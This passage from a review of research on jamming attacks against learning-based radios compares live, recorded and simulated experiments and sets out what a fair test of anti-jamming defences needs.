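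The experiment also shows a protection that the channel-access simulations leave out. When a transmission fails, a 5G base station requests a retransmission and combines the copies it has received, so a jammed slot does not necessarily mean lost data. The simulations count every jammed slot as a complete failure. Retransmissions use up capacity, though, and Alaimo and colleagues saw the phone transmit much more often than normal.

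### Live radios, recordings and simulations

A jammer can do serious damage without learning. The survey *Jamming Attacks and Anti-Jamming Strategies in Wireless Networks* (2021) describes experiments in which reactive jamming reduced the throughput of real Wi-Fi networks to nearly zero. Live tests have not yet established how much learning adds to the damage, or how well a learned defence copes.

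*Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming via Spectral Perception* (Barajas, Jeardoe and colleagues, 2026) reports a live test of a defence that used machine learning only to detect the attack. A small robot drove around a square while a transmitter 2 to 4 metres away jammed its Wi-Fi for five seconds with a constant tone on a fixed frequency. A trained classifier detected the jamming, and the robot switched to a second connection that it had kept ready in another band. Communication recovered in 141 milliseconds on average, and the robot strayed 78.9% less from its path than when it had to leave one network and join the other. Barajas and colleagues acknowledge that a jammer able to follow the robot across bands could defeat the method, but they did not test one.

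Recorded signals are more realistic than simulated ones, but they don't change in response to what either side does. *Cooperative Mitigation against Learning-Based Reactive Jammers* collected energy readings from real radios before and after the victim used its countermeasure, then trained and tested the jammer's classifiers on them. The classifiers usually failed to detect the countermeasure. This supports the claim that it is hard to notice, but the experiment did not let a jammer act on a possible detection, collect new data and try again.

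| Evidence | Study | Jammer | Radio or defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live radio | Alaimo and colleagues, 2026 | Fixed rule, with advance knowledge of the schedule | 5G phone (compromised) and base station, both built from software radios |
| Live radio | Barajas and colleagues, 2026 | Constant tone | Trained detector and a fixed switching rule |
| Recorded signals | *Cooperative Mitigation against Learning-Based Reactive Jammers*, 2026 | Trained classifiers | Fixed cooperative scheme |
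| Simulation | Sagduyu and colleagues, 2025 | Changing rules | Reinforcement learning |
| Simulation | Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |

In this table, only the simulations use reinforcement learning, but researchers have begun to move it onto hardware. *StormWave* (2026), a portable platform for testing how well radios withstand interference, cites a paper that, according to its title, implements a jamming system based on multi-agent reinforcement learning in software radio. *StormWave* leaves learning-driven interference to future work. Regulations on radio emissions make large live jamming tests difficult, which helps explain the reliance on simulation.

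None of the works discussed here documents an attack on a learning radio in commercial or military service. This is only weak evidence that learning radios are safe, because few may be in service, and an operator that notices a drop in throughput may be unable to tell whether an attacker caused it.

### What a sound test needs

A defence should be tested against a jammer that has had time to adapt to it. The 2020 jammer did not have that time. A fairer test would give it another 200,000 slots against the defended radio and let its designers change its reward or network. The test should also include simple opponents, such as a jammer that blocks one of the two good channels at random.

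A fair comparison between jammers needs equal total energy over the whole run as well as equal power in each slot. Blocking three channels all the time uses ten times as much energy as blocking one channel in 30% of slots, if the power per channel is the same. The jammer's power relative to the user's also matters. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the learning jammer transmits at 100 watts and the user at 1 watt. All the defences face this same jammer, so the ranking is fair, but the throughput figures might be quite different against a weaker one.

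Neural networks start from random weights, so results vary between runs and a few runs can miss a serious failure. Zhang and colleagues average each curve over five runs. If a defence collapses in 20% of runs, there is a 33% chance that it won't collapse in any of five runs, compared with about 1% for 20 runs. Researchers should also report individual runs, since an average can hide collapses like those in the 2021 power-control experiment.

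Whether a defence is worth using can depend on how much it lowers performance when nobody is attacking. Suppose a radio cannot detect attacks and therefore always uses the two orthogonal policies, spending equal time on each. It succeeds in about 76% of slots without jamming and 52% with it. An undefended radio that keeps exploring succeeds in over 85% of slots without jamming and 14% with it. By these figures, the defence improves the overall success rate only if jamming is present more than about a fifth of the time.

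Researchers should report recovery time in seconds and measure it from the reward in each slot or short interval, not from a running average over a long window. It also helps to measure what the link's user cares about, as Barajas and colleagues did with the robot's path.

Finally, experiments should compare a learned defence with random hopping and with simple controllers that do not learn. If all 16 channels are good and a jammer blocks one, random hopping succeeds in almost 94% of slots, which leaves little for learning to improve. If only two are good, it succeeds in less than 13% even without a jammer, so beating it is weak evidence that a learned defence is good. A better baseline in that case would sense the band and hop at random among the channels that look clean. For power control, Sagduyu and colleagues compared their learning radio with transmitters that never changed their power.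 A rule that lowers the power after each jammed transmission and raises it slightly after each clean one would be a harder test and show how much of the gain requires learning.
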